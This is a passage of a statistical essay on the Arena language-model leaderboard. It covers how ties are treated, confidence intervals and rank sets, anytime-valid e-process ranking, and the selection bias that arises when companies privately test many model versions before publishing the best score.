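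The weights work well with Borda scores, which average the shares. They cause a problem in Frauen and colleagues' version of the log-odds projection, which takes the log-odds of only the first-listed model's share in each pair. If A comes first in the list, the projection uses A's 60% and puts A ahead by 70 points. If B comes first, it uses B's 50% and puts the two models level. A ranking shouldn't depend on the order of the list, so anyone using this version should first rescale the two shares to add up to 100%.

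### Easy prompts and similar models

Tang and colleagues tested whether ties contain useful information about the gap between two models. They used 106,000 text battles, 24,000 search battles and 30,000 image battles to test four rating systems that update scores after each vote: Elo, a version of Bradley-Terry, and Glicko-2 and TrueSkill, which also track how uncertain each rating is.

In such systems, a tie usually moves the two ratings closer together. If a model rated 1,100 ties with one rated 1,000, Elo with K equal to 32 moves about 4.5 points from the first to the second. Tang and colleagues went through the battles in order, predicting each outcome from the current ratings and then updating them. They did this once with all the updates and once without those from ties. In both runs, the systems still predicted ties as well as wins.

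Leaving out the tie updates improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. These gains are small. Bradley-Terry's accuracy on search battles, for example, rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of updates at random didn't help, so the gain comes from ignoring ties rather than from using fewer votes.

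The experiment is good evidence against the usual tie update but weaker evidence against Arena's method, which fits all the votes at once. In a sequential system, every tie between unequal models shifts their ratings, and later votes must reverse the shift. A single fit avoids these temporary errors.

To find out what makes a tie likely, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts of 3,000 text battles from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Compared with other prompts, those rated 0 for difficulty were 1.37 times as likely to produce a tie, and those rated 0 for subjectivity were 1.35 times as likely. If 35% of other battles end in a tie, about 48% of battles on the easiest prompts do. Most other ratings made no clear difference, although the most subjective prompts produced fewer ties.

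The gap between the models' ratings had little effect on how often battles ended in ties. Only the tenth of battles with the largest gaps had noticeably fewer ties, with risk ratios of 0.89 to 0.96. Tang and colleagues conclude that ties depend more on the prompt than on whether the models are equally strong.

The weak effect of the rating gap is still consistent with Davidson's model. With ν at 2.04, it predicts ties in 50.5% of votes between equal models, 49.5% when one leads by 100 points, and 46.6% when one leads by 200. The relative drop at 200 points is 8%, similar to what Tang and colleagues observed for their most unequal pairs. The Rao-Kupper model fits less well, since the threshold from our example implies a relative drop of more than 20% at 200 points.

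Prompts also can't fully explain ties, because related models tie more often than unrelated ones. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* reports this for different sizes of one generation (43% of votes are ties, against 35% for unrelated models) and for versions of one model. Closeness in score doesn't account for the difference. When pairs are grouped by score gap, it holds in every group for size pairs and in three of the four groups that contain version pairs. Different prompts are also an unlikely cause, because related and unrelated pairs receive a similar mix.

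Similar answers may explain both results. Pairs of models with more similar wording tie more often, with a correlation of 0.36 to 0.43. Tang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for ties on objective prompts, where two models are more likely to arrive at the same answer. Any two models give similar answers when a prompt has one correct answer, and models with a shared origin do so on many prompts.

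Tang and colleagues are therefore probably right that a tie is poor evidence of equal overall strength, but their focus on the prompt is too narrow. A rating system that adjusted only for the prompt's difficulty and subjectivity would still fail to account for the extra ties between versions of the same model. Ordinary ties and "both are bad" votes also need to be treated separately. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* fits Davidson's model with tie rates that depend on how the language models are related. It finds that votes between versions of the same model are 1.21 times as decisive as their scores imply if "both are bad" counts as a tie, and 1.43 times if only ordinary ties do.

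### Scores before and after May 2026

Arena has counted no ties in votes from ordinary chats since May 2026, because it discards the battles that people skip. This can widen the gaps between models even if nobody's preferences change.

If everyone who would have called A and B a tie skips instead, the battles inside chats give A 60%, while the ordinary battles still give it 55% under half-wins. If a fifth of the votes on this pair come from chats, A's combined share is then 56% and its lead grows from 35 points to 42. If the undecided people pick a side at random instead of skipping, the lead stays at 35. The effect depends on what people do when they have no preference, which we can't determine from the recorded wins.

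The position and company terms that Arena added for these battles don't correct this, because they don't change how score gaps relate to win rates. The longer, harder prompts in these battles might also have led to fewer ties even with a tie button.

A lead that grew between early and late 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the better model improved or that people came to prefer it more strongly. Arena also planned to add the chat votes from March to May gradually over the month after the announcement, so the scale did not change on a single date. Models that Arena retired before March 2026 have none of these votes, so gaps among current models may also be stretched compared with gaps among older ones.

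The order of the models is more reliable than the size of the gaps between their scores, because stretching every gap equally wouldn't change any ranks. But tie rates differ between pairs, so removing ties could still change the order of closely matched models. Arena could check this by publishing a second fit that drops the ties from ordinary battles as well. If the people who skip are mostly those who would have voted for a tie, that fit would treat old and new votes alike.

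## Confidence intervals for scores and for ranks

The plus-or-minus figure that Arena publishes with each score covers chance variation in the votes, but not errors that would recur in every sample, such as counting the wrong votes. Readers use it to judge how precisely Arena has measured a model's score, whether one model really scores higher than another, and which rank a model holds. An interval that is right for a single score can mislead readers about the comparison between models and about rank.

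### Where the standard error comes from

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and its target over repeated samples. A 95% interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate.

The simplest way to calculate a standard error uses the curvature of the log-likelihood. If the log-likelihood falls steeply on both sides of its maximum, slightly different scores fit the votes much worse, so the votes determine the scores precisely. With two models, n votes and a fitted win probability p, the curvature is n p(1 − p). The variance of the score difference, which is the square of its standard error, is the inverse:

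variance = 1/(n p(1 − p))

If A wins 55 of 100 votes, its estimated lead has a variance of 1/24.75, or 0.040, and a standard error of 0.20 in log-odds, or 35 points. The lead itself is also 35 points, so its 95% interval runs from −34 to 103. Four times as many votes would halve the standard error.

This calculation assumes that votes vary as much as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The sandwich formula measures the variation instead. Each vote has an error, the result minus the fitted win probability, and for two models the formula is

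variance = (sum of squared errors)/(n p(1 − p))²

With many models, the curvature is a matrix, and the sandwich estimate of the variance multiplies the squared-error term on each side by the inverse of that matrix.

For a single pair of models, the two formulas differ only when there are ties. In the earlier example with 30 votes for A, 20 for B and 50 ties, counting each tie as half a win also gives A 55%. But a tie is only 0.05 away from 0.55, while a win is 0.45 away and a loss is 0.55 away, so the squared errors add up to 12.25 instead of the 24.75 for 55 wins and 45 losses. The standard error falls from 35 points to 25. The curvature formula makes this interval too wide because it treats the 50 ties as 25 wins and 25 losses.

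Weights cause the opposite problem. If a vote has a weight of 10, the curvature formula wrongly counts it as ten separate votes, while the sandwich formula correctly counts it as one vote with ten times the influence.

Chiang and colleagues use the sandwich formula because results by Peter Huber and Halbert White show that it works in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry model is false. In that case, though, the interval is valid only for the best-fitting scores. In the three-model example with all pairs equally frequent, these scores put B 26 points ahead of A, although 55% of people prefer A to B. With enough votes, a valid interval for B's lead would exclude zero.

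The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the scores without a formula. It draws a new dataset of the same size from the recorded votes, with replacement, so some votes appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits the scores to the new dataset. After repeating both steps many times, it measures how much the scores vary. For the 100 votes with ties, it would give a standard error of about 25 points, as the sandwich estimator does.

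Chiang and colleagues compared the sandwich with one type of bootstrap in simulations and chose the sandwich because its intervals were narrower in large samples. They also checked coverage on votes generated from known Bradley-Terry scores, and the intervals contained the true scores about as often as they should, regardless of the number of models. But votes generated this way are independent and follow the product rule, so the check can't show how well the intervals work when real votes violate either assumption.

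Arena's public code continued to use the bootstrap, which is slow because it refits the model to each resampled dataset. Clayton's *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations* describes cutting the calculation from 19 minutes to 8 seconds, partly by merging identical votes. In December 2025, LMArena's Arena-Rank package replaced the bootstrap with a closed-form calculation, presumably the sandwich estimator. Together with other changes, this made the code more than 30 times as fast as the old public version.

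### Several votes from one person

As ordinarily used, all three methods treat every vote as independent. But votes from the same user may be related, since someone who likes long answers will tend to favour wordy models each time they vote. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of 2.7 per user.

None of the three methods accounts for the tendency of one person's errors to go in the same direction. The curvature formula counts each vote in full, as if it were independent of the others. The sandwich formula squares each vote's error separately. The bootstrap redraws single votes, which breaks up the groups that came from the same person. All three therefore tend to produce intervals that are too narrow.

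For a simple average, if each person casts m votes and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With a correlation ρ of 0.1, the standard error would be about 8% larger if people cast an average of 2.7 votes each, and nearly twice as large if everyone cast 30. The true correlation on Arena may be small, because Arena draws a new pair of models for each prompt and one person rarely judges the same pair many times. The problem is probably worse on small leaderboards, where a few enthusiasts can supply a large share of the votes.

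The sandwich and the bootstrap are easy to adjust for multiple votes from the same person. The sandwich can add up each person's errors before squaring them, and the bootstrap can resample people instead of votes. The curvature formula has no such correction because it doesn't use the errors. Both adjustments require knowing which votes came from the same person. LMArena can at least group votes by session, since it has counted 118 votes in one session.

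### One score and one pair

The uncertainty of a single score depends partly on where we set the zero point, which is a convention. In the example where A leads B by 35 points with a standard error of 35, we could fix B's score at 1,000. B's score would then have no uncertainty, and A's would have a standard error of 35. If we instead fix the average of the two scores, each has a standard error of 17.5. A's lead has a standard error of 35 in both cases.

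To find out whether one model's score is higher than another's, we need the standard error of the difference:

SE(A − B) = √(variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance)

The covariance describes how the errors in the two scores move together. Arena-Rank's example output lists a variance for each model but no covariances. Two of its rows are:

| Model | Score | Variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
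| Grok 3 preview | 1,071.28 | 14.93 | 1,063.70 to 1,078.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,061.26 | 9.22 | 1,055.31 to 1,067.22 |

Grok leads by 10.02 points. If we ignore the covariance, the standard error of the lead is √24.15, or 4.91 points, so the lead is 2.04 standard errors, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 19.6 points. In an ordinary test of this one pair, we would therefore conclude that Grok's score is higher, even though the two models' intervals overlap between 1,063.70 and 1,067.22.

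The covariance probably doesn't change the result much. If all 53 models met equally often and their scores had a fixed average, the covariance would be slightly negative and the lead would be 2.02 standard errors. Unequal pairings could raise or lower that figure, possibly taking it below 1.96.

Requiring the two models' intervals to be separate is stricter than testing the difference between their scores, because the scores are unlikely to both have large errors in opposite directions. Grok would need a lead of 13.5 points for the intervals to separate, but only 9.6 to pass the test of the difference. When the two standard errors are equal, requiring separate intervals falsely finds a difference between equal models in about 0.6% of samples, compared with 5% for the test of the difference.

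A lead can also be statistically clear but too small to matter. Ten points correspond to a win probability of 51.4%, and the upper end of the interval to only 53%.

### Arena's rank spread

A model's rank depends on every other model's score as well as its own. Arena expresses the uncertainty in a rank through the rank spread, which LMArena introduced in November 2025. It calculates the two ends from the 95% intervals for the scores:

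best rank = 1 + the number of other models whose lower end is above this model's upper end

worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end

In LMArena's example, model C is third by score among five models, A to E. Only A's confidence interval lies entirely above C's, so C's best rank is 2. The intervals for A, B, D and E all extend above the lower end of C's, so C's worst rank is 5.

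The rank spread appears next to the raw rank, which orders the models by score without ties. Before the change, Arena displayed only the best rank, which favoured models with wide intervals, such as new ones with few votes. The table shows both rules applied to some of the ten leading models in Arena-Rank's example.

| Model | 95% interval | Raw rank | Best rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,117.6 to 1,130.5 | 1 | 1 |
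| Grok 4 | 1,078.4 to 1,108.3 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview (May) | 1,064.6 to 1,085.1 | 6 | 2 |
| Grok 3 preview | 1,063.7 to 1,078.9 | 8 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,055.3 to 1,067.2 | 10 | 6 |

Under the old rule, five models would have shared second place, and Grok 3 preview would have been third instead of eighth. The raw rank is a better single estimate, as long as readers also look at the spread.

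LMArena also says that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap. This is a poor test of whether a particular pair is tied. Grok 4's rank spread runs from 2 to at least 8, because seven other models in the top ten have score intervals whose upper ends are above its lower end of 1,078.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rank spread starts at 6, so the two models count as tied. Yet Grok 4's entire score interval is above Gemini 2.5 Flash's, and its lead of 32 points is 3.9 standard errors (again ignoring covariance). Their rank spreads overlap because of uncertainty about the models between them.

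### Intervals that hold for the whole table

Checking whether two models' 95% intervals overlap is a strict test for one pair, but it isn't strict enough for a long table. Each interval doesn't contain the model's true score in 5% of samples, so a board with 427 models should have about 21 such intervals. If ten models' intervals were independent, all ten would contain their true scores only 60% of the time.

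An error in any of the comparisons behind a rank can make the rank wrong. Chiang and colleagues therefore note that the ranking "technically" requires simultaneous intervals, which all contain their true values at once with 95% probability. They report both simultaneous and separate intervals because the simultaneous ones are wider. LMArena left its score intervals unchanged when it introduced the rank spread. The intervals in Arena-Rank's example extend 1.96 standard errors to each side, as separate 95% intervals do. Rank spreads built from separate intervals have no 95% guarantee for the whole table.

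Suppose ten models are equally good and have independent scores, each with a standard error of 3.5 points. Any claim that one model is better than another is then false. The table gives the smallest lead that counts as a difference under each rule and the chance of at least one false claim.

| Rule | Lead needed | At least one false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Test each pair separately at 5% | 9.7 points | 63% |
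| Separate 95% intervals don't overlap | 13.7 points | 15% |
| Simultaneous intervals for all differences | 15.7 points | 5% |
| Bonferroni intervals for scores don't overlap | 19.6 points | under 1% |
| Chi-square intervals for scores don't overlap | 28.8 points | under 1% |

With 53 equal models, the chance that at least one pair of separate intervals doesn't overlap rises from 15% to 83%. Real models aren't all equal, so the actual error rate is lower, but leading models are often close.

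The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed 5% error equally among the intervals. The chi-square method, which Chiang and colleagues used, finds a region that contains the whole list of scores with 95% probability, then takes each score's range within that region. Both methods are valid, but they require a larger lead than necessary to rank one model above another.

It is more efficient to work with the differences directly, because they determine the ranks. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, explain how to do this, following a method that the economist Magne Mogstad and colleagues developed for ranking things such as neighbourhoods:

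1. Estimate every score difference and its standard error, including the covariance.
2. Simulate the errors many times from their estimated distribution, and record the largest error each time, measured in standard errors.
3. Find the value that this largest error stays below in 95% of simulations, and use it in place of 1.96. For ten equally precise models, it is about 3.16.
4. Count the models that are clearly better than model j and those that are clearly worse, meaning that the interval for the difference excludes zero.

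With K models, the rank set for model j runs from 1 plus the number of clearly better models to K minus the number of clearly worse ones. If every interval for a difference contains the true difference, every rank set contains the true rank. Under this rule, Grok 3 preview's lead of 2.04 standard errors over Gemini 2.5 Flash is too small to make it clearly better, because among ten equal models, the largest gap between any two would be at least that big in 57% of samples.

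The right rule depends on the question. Someone who decided in advance to compare Grok 3 preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash can use the ordinary test for a single difference. A developer interested only in its own model's rank needs a marginal rank set, which allows for that model's nine comparisons and requires a difference of about 2.7 standard errors. Anyone looking through the table for interesting differences needs simultaneous rank sets.

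### Ranks for one kind of prompt

A ranking for one kind of prompt is based on fewer votes than the overall ranking, so its ranks are less certain. Sargent and colleagues give an example from Arena's math leaderboard in October 2026, where the top model's rank set ran from 1 to 29 and the sets for the top five models contained 27 possible ranks on average.

First place on that board was therefore weak evidence that people preferred the model to, say, the one in 15th place. But rank 29 was not necessarily as likely as rank 1, and it might still be possible to separate some of these models. If the sets came from Arena's overlap rule, a test of one pair chosen in advance might find a difference.

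Avelar Menendez and colleagues try to get more from the votes by fitting all kinds of prompt together. In their model, the score of language model j on a prompt is

θ<sub>j</sub>(x) = β<sub>0j</sub> + x·β<sub>j</sub>

where x lists features of the prompt, such as its length or whether it involves code. Each language model has a basic score and an adjustment for each feature. The Bradley-Terry model then applies to the adjusted scores, so the order of the language models can change from prompt to prompt.

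The researchers applied this to ten models in LMArena's 2025 release, using ten labels for the prompts and leaving out ties. On prompts labelled only as problem-solving, eight of the ten models had a 95% rank set that included first place. Amazon Nova Pro's set ran from 1 to 10, so the votes gave no usable information about its rank. On prompts labelled only as specific (asking for something precise), Grok 4 came first, and its rank set contained only rank 1.

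That result needs some caution because the confidence sets are marginal. Each has its own 5% chance of missing the true rank, so about five of the 100 sets in the researchers' tables would miss even if every assumption held. A reader who picks the narrowest set is more likely than usual to pick one that misses. The model also assumes that label effects are additive, and the analysis splits long conversations into comparisons that it treats as independent.

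The method can at least show when evidence is lacking. Using an older set of about 55,000 votes, the researchers let the scores of five models vary with prompt length. The estimated order changed as prompts got longer, but the rank sets also widened. For extremely long prompts, every model's set eventually covered all five ranks, because the votes weren't enough evidence that length affected any two models differently.

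### Checking the board again and again

Even a simultaneous 95% interval guarantees its stated coverage only for a single look at the results, at a time that doesn't depend on the votes. Arena updates its leaderboard as votes arrive, and people check it repeatedly. Each check is another opportunity for a false lead to appear by chance, and a company may announce that its model is first on the first day it appears to lead.

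These opportunities add up quickly. In 1969, Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated that testing the same growing dataset five times at the 5% level gives a false positive about 14% of the time. The rate rises to about 25% with 20 tests, and with unlimited testing a false positive is eventually certain.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, measured how repeatedly checking the results affects rank sets. They simulated six equally accurate models answering the same 2,000 test questions and computed rank sets at 200 points during the test. They corrected the sets for the number of model pairs but not for the number of times they checked the results.

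| Rank sets based on | One planned look | 200 looks |
|---|---|---|
| Exact McNemar test | 3.3% | 30% |
| Paired z-test | 3.6% | 51% |

Each percentage is the share of 5,000 runs that had at least one false statement, at a nominal 5% level. Both methods worked as intended with a single look at the data, so repeated looks caused all the extra errors.

Errors are most common when all six models are identical. When the simulated models differed in accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points, looking at the results 200 times produced errors in 4.6% of runs with the first test and 11.7% with the second. On real benchmark results for 20 leading models, repeated looks produced errors in at most 4% of runs when the test suited the type of score. On a preference leaderboard, repeated looks are therefore most likely to cause errors among models that people like about equally, and the order of those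 models also attracts the most attention.

### Measuring evidence by betting

An anytime-valid method keeps its error rate no matter how often people check the results. Recent methods of this kind treat evidence as winnings from a bet. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that people do not prefer A to B. Before each vote, the gambler stakes 10% of their money on A at even odds, so their money grows by 10% if A wins and shrinks by 10% if B wins.

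Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, write the general rule for human votes on a pair as

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(y − ½))

where y is 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins, and λ sets the size of the bet (0.2 in our example). If we count a tie as y = ½, the wealth stays the same. The gambler can change λ after every vote, as long as they choose it before seeing the next one.

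If the doubter is right and A wins at most half the time, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's expected wealth never rises above $1. Ville's inequality, from 1939, then limits how often the gambler can get rich by luck:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α at 5%, the threshold is $20. If the gambler reached $20 in more than 5% of fair games, they could quit at that moment and end with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The 5% limit applies to the chance of ever reaching $20, so we can check the wealth after each vote and declare A better as soon as it reaches that amount.

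Statisticians call such a record of wealth an e-process. It can't be negative, and if the doubted claim is true, its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time.

With 55 wins for A in 100 votes, the gambler has only $1.65, which is little evidence. With 330 wins in 600 votes, they have just over $20. An ordinary test planned for a single look would need about 380 votes at the same win rate, so unlimited looking requires more votes in this case. However, evaluators can stop collecting votes whenever the evidence is strong enough, which can save votes.

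The size of the bet affects how quickly evidence accumulates, but not the error rate. If people prefer A 55% of the time, a gambler who stakes half their money on each vote will almost certainly go broke, because the losses outweigh the gains. Khosravi and Huo avoid relying on one bet size by averaging the wealth of five gamblers who stake between 3% and 50%. In a simulation with six closely matched models, this average established 14.0 of the 15 true differences after 20,000 test questions, compared with 7.0 for a single gambler with a fixed stake of 25%.

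### Ranks that stay valid over time

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses e-processes to rank models from human votes. For each pair of models, its method, SERPANT, tests whether people prefer one to the other, while controlling the chance of making any false claim at any time. It chooses new pairs in a tournament that depends on earlier results, and it can identify the top k models.

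Khosravi and Huo explain that SERPANT uses a Bonferroni correction for the number of pairs. M models form M(M − 1) ordered pairs, so the wealth for each pair must reach M(M − 1)/α. At α = 0.05, the threshold is $1,800 for ten models and about $3.6 million for Arena's 427. Wealth grows exponentially when a preference is real, so the number of votes needed rises much more slowly than the threshold. At a win rate of 55% and a stake of 10%, the gambler needs about 1,500 votes to reach the first threshold and 3,000 to reach the second.

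Closely matched models are much harder to rank. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Gemini 4 Argon in November 2026 implied a win rate of 51%. Even with the best possible stake, it would take about 75,000 votes between these two models to establish that preference under the threshold for 427 models.

Tests of this kind directly check whether people prefer A to B, without assuming that one score per model explains the votes. However, they don't use votes from comparisons with other models. SERPANT uses transitivity to recover some of this information, ranking A above C if it has established that A beats B and B beats C. This is valid only if majority preferences contain no cycles, which seems roughly true of Arena's votes.

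The betting argument also depends on how the votes arise. According to Khosravi and Huo, Gu and colleagues assume independent prompts from a fixed population. If one person votes on the same pair several times, their early votes help predict the later ones. A gambler could then profit even if the population as a whole has no preference.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, found this kind of failure in simulations of benchmark tests. Methods that assumed independent test items made too many false claims when several observations came from the same dialogue. To fix this, they grouped dependent observations into blocks and treated each block as one piece of evidence. A preference leaderboard could similarly combine each person's votes on a pair into a single bet.

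Khosravi and Huo's method applies to leaderboards on which all models answer the same test questions. It starts with every possible order of the models, including ties (13 orders for three models and 545,835 for eight). For each claim that one model is more accurate than another, a separate hypothetical gambler bets that the claim is true. The method rejects an order once the gamblers whose claims contradict that order have an average wealth of at least $20. A model's rank set contains every rank it holds in the remaining orders.

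In the simulation with six equal models and 200 looks, this method produced a false statement in 1.6% of runs. But it can be slow to separate good models. For 20 leading models on MMLU, a large test of general knowledge, it had established half of the 190 true differences after half of the questions. After half of the questions on ARC-Challenge, a set of about 1,200 science questions, it had established almost none. Repeated looking wasn't the main reason, because the best single-look method did only about as well as this one on both tests.

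Khosravi and Huo exclude pairwise votes from their method. To decide which orders are possible, the method assumes that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. This always holds for average test scores, but a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The method also requires a fixed set of models and a result for every active model on every question, whereas Arena keeps adding models and shows each prompt to only two of them.

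## Which votes are counted

Confidence intervals don't account for some preferences being less likely than others to become votes. Suppose 1,000 people each see one answer from model A and one from model B, and 550 of them prefer A's. If half of A's supporters and 70% of B's vote, Arena records 275 votes for A and 315 for B. A's share is 46.6%, with a 95% interval from about 43% to 51%. A hundred times as many votes would narrow the interval to 46.2% to 47.0%, moving its upper end further from the true 55%.

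This error wouldn't arise if the unrecorded votes were missing at random, as Frauen and colleagues assume. Under this assumption, whether a vote is recorded for a given prompt doesn't depend on which answer the voter prefers. Arena can have far more votes on code than on poems without violating the assumption. But it fails if people who prefer B's answer to a prompt are more likely to vote than people who prefer A's. We can't detect this from the recorded votes alone, so we have to look at how votes come about.

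### Rare pairs, volunteers and skipped battles

The condition is easiest to defend for pairs that Arena rarely shows. Arena chooses the two models before anyone sees their answers, so its choice can't depend on the coming vote. Weighting votes by inverse selection probability then corrects for unequal frequencies. But weighting can't supply votes on pairs Arena has never shown, or votes on today's prompts for models it has retired. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, therefore goes too far in saying that "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set, the Arena scores remain unbiased".

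In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the best-known critique of Arena, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated the effect of retiring a model. Four models took part in 1,000 battles mostly on one kind of task, then 1,000 mostly on another. Model B had a 90% chance of beating model D on the first task but only 20% on the second. When D retired halfway through, the Bradley-Terry ranking changed completely, with A and D too low and B and C too high. D's later votes were missing at random, since its retirement had nothing to do with how people would have voted on a given task. The ranking was still wrong because the fit ignored the task. Having votes missing at random therefore helps only if the analysis takes the prompt into account.

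Arena's prompts have changed in a similar way. Singh and colleagues report that Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. By April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models they tracked had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired.

Volunteers choose their own prompts, and their choices determine which prompts the ranking represents, though this doesn't violate the condition. In an early release of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. A more serious problem arises if Arena's voters judge the same answers differently from other people. For example, a programmer might prefer a short answer when a beginner would prefer a long one. If most voters are programmers, adjusting for the prompt won't correct the result.

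The battles people skip in ordinary chats are the clearest violation, since many of the missing votes would probably have been ties. Besides widening the gaps between scores, skipping could reverse a preference if the decision to skip depended on which answer the person would have chosen. For example, people who dislike long answers might give up before voting.

Arena could limit this uncertainty by publishing how often people skip each pair. If 10% skip and A wins 55% of the remaining battles, then between 49.5% and 59.5% of the people shown the pair prefer A, depending on the preferences of those who skipped. If 2% skip, the range is 53.9% to 55.9%, and the skipped votes can't reverse the result.

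### Private tests

The public ranking sometimes leaves out all of a model's votes. A company can test several unreleased versions on Arena under code names, see their scores privately and release the one it likes best. The public then sees only that version's score.

To find out how common this was, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They attributed 27 unreleased versions on the main board to Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, and 10 to Google. These counts are approximate because a model's answer about its maker can be wrong. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which began the study after suspecting that Arena was showing one of its models too rarely.

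People may also vote on a different version of a model from the one they can later use. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that the Llama 4 Maverick it had tested was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry. Collecting more votes on the customised version would not have shown how much people liked the public one.

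### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a company tests two equally good versions. Each estimated score equals the true score plus an error, e<sub>1</sub> or e<sub>2</sub>, and both errors average zero. If the company publishes the higher score, the error in that score is

max(e<sub>1</sub>, e<sub>2</sub>) = (e<sub>1</sub> + e<sub>2</sub>)/2 + |e<sub>1</sub> − e<sub>2</sub>|/2

The first term averages zero, and the second is positive whenever the errors differ. The published score is therefore too high on average, even though each score is unbiased by itself.

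Singh and colleagues prove the same for any number of versions. If one estimate falls below x with probability F(x), then N independent estimates all fall below x with probability F(x)<sup>N</sup>. This is smaller than F(x) unless F(x) is 0 or 1, so the highest estimate tends to be larger than a typical one.

The size of the bias depends on the standard error, s. The table assumes that the versions are equally good and that their errors are independent and normally distributed. The last column uses s = 6.3 points, roughly the standard error after 3,000 decisive votes against evenly matched opponents.

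| Versions tested | Average bias of the best score | Bias in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 s | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 s | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 s | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 s | 14 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site in March 2025 by submitting two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had an interval of about 20 points on either side, so a 17-point difference is unsurprising. But a company that could publish only the higher score would still have moved above those four models by luck.

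The researchers also submitted two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in internal tests. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. This gap may reflect a real difference as well as chance.

### How large the advantage is

The paper's simulation suggests a much larger advantage than the table does. Singh and colleagues say in their summary of the results that testing just 10 versions raises the best score by about 100 points, but in their description of the simulation they give about 50 points for 20 versions. In either case, most of the gain comes from the assumption that some versions really are better than others. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies that the versions' estimated scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If the standard error is 6.3, only about 3 of the 50 points come from luck, and the other 47 come from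 choosing a version that voters really prefer.

Arena made the same distinction in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*: "Any non-trivial boost in Arena score has to come from substantial model improvements." It added that "a good benchmark should help people find the best model". In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the simulated gain depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed. In its own simulation, based on real votes, Arena found a bias of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to the 14 points in the table, which somewhat overstates the standard error because it ignores ties.

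Arena is right that luck alone wouldn't normally add 100 points to a score based on thousands of votes. But an 11-point bias can still matter at the top of the board, where Gemini 4 Carbon leads by 7 points.

A company that tests 27 versions of a model and chooses among them can outrank a company that tests only one, even if the second company's models are better on average. Choosing a better version isn't a statistical error, and the ranking may be right about the two released models. But readers may wrongly conclude that the higher-ranked company generally builds better models.

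The chosen version may also be better only on the kinds of prompt that Arena's users write. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons on a set of difficult Arena prompts. The gain did not carry over to the general knowledge test MMLU, where their accuracy was 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

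LMArena replied that the experiment used 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, so it couldn't show an equal gain in human votes. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but the experiment still shows that training on Arena's prompts can improve results on similar prompts without improving general knowledge. Companies that test more versions receive more of those prompts.

### What Arena has changed

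LMArena (2025) revised its policy in May 2025, a month after the critique appeared. If a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel before release, Arena would mark the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. In September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag for every model that had been tested anonymously before release, however many versions the company had tried. The tag stays until Arena has "enough" fresh votes, but the current policy doesn't give a number.

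Fresh votes help because they had no part in choosing the version. But if the old votes still count, the bias fades only gradually:

remaining bias = original bias × old votes/(old votes + fresh votes)

With 3,000 old votes and a bias of 11 points, 2,000 fresh votes would reduce the bias to about 7 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take 30,000 fresh votes. Scoring the model on fresh votes alone would remove the bias at once, though the interval would be wider at first.

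Arena has done something similar at least once. On 12 July 2026, it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four boards, using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena (2026) had announced the model's return to the site on that date. The changelog doesn't include a reason for this, and the current policy doesn't require the same recalculation for other models.

The new rules address several criticisms. Singh and colleagues had described private testing as an unstated privilege for a few companies. LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine such models for Cohere in 2025. The policy now allows any provider to test several versions if Arena has capacity. Since June 2025, Arena has kept a public list of models it has retired from battles.

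To prevent another case like Llama 4, Arena now requires a company that wants an early score to confirm in writing that it will release the same model it tested. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can be tested again.

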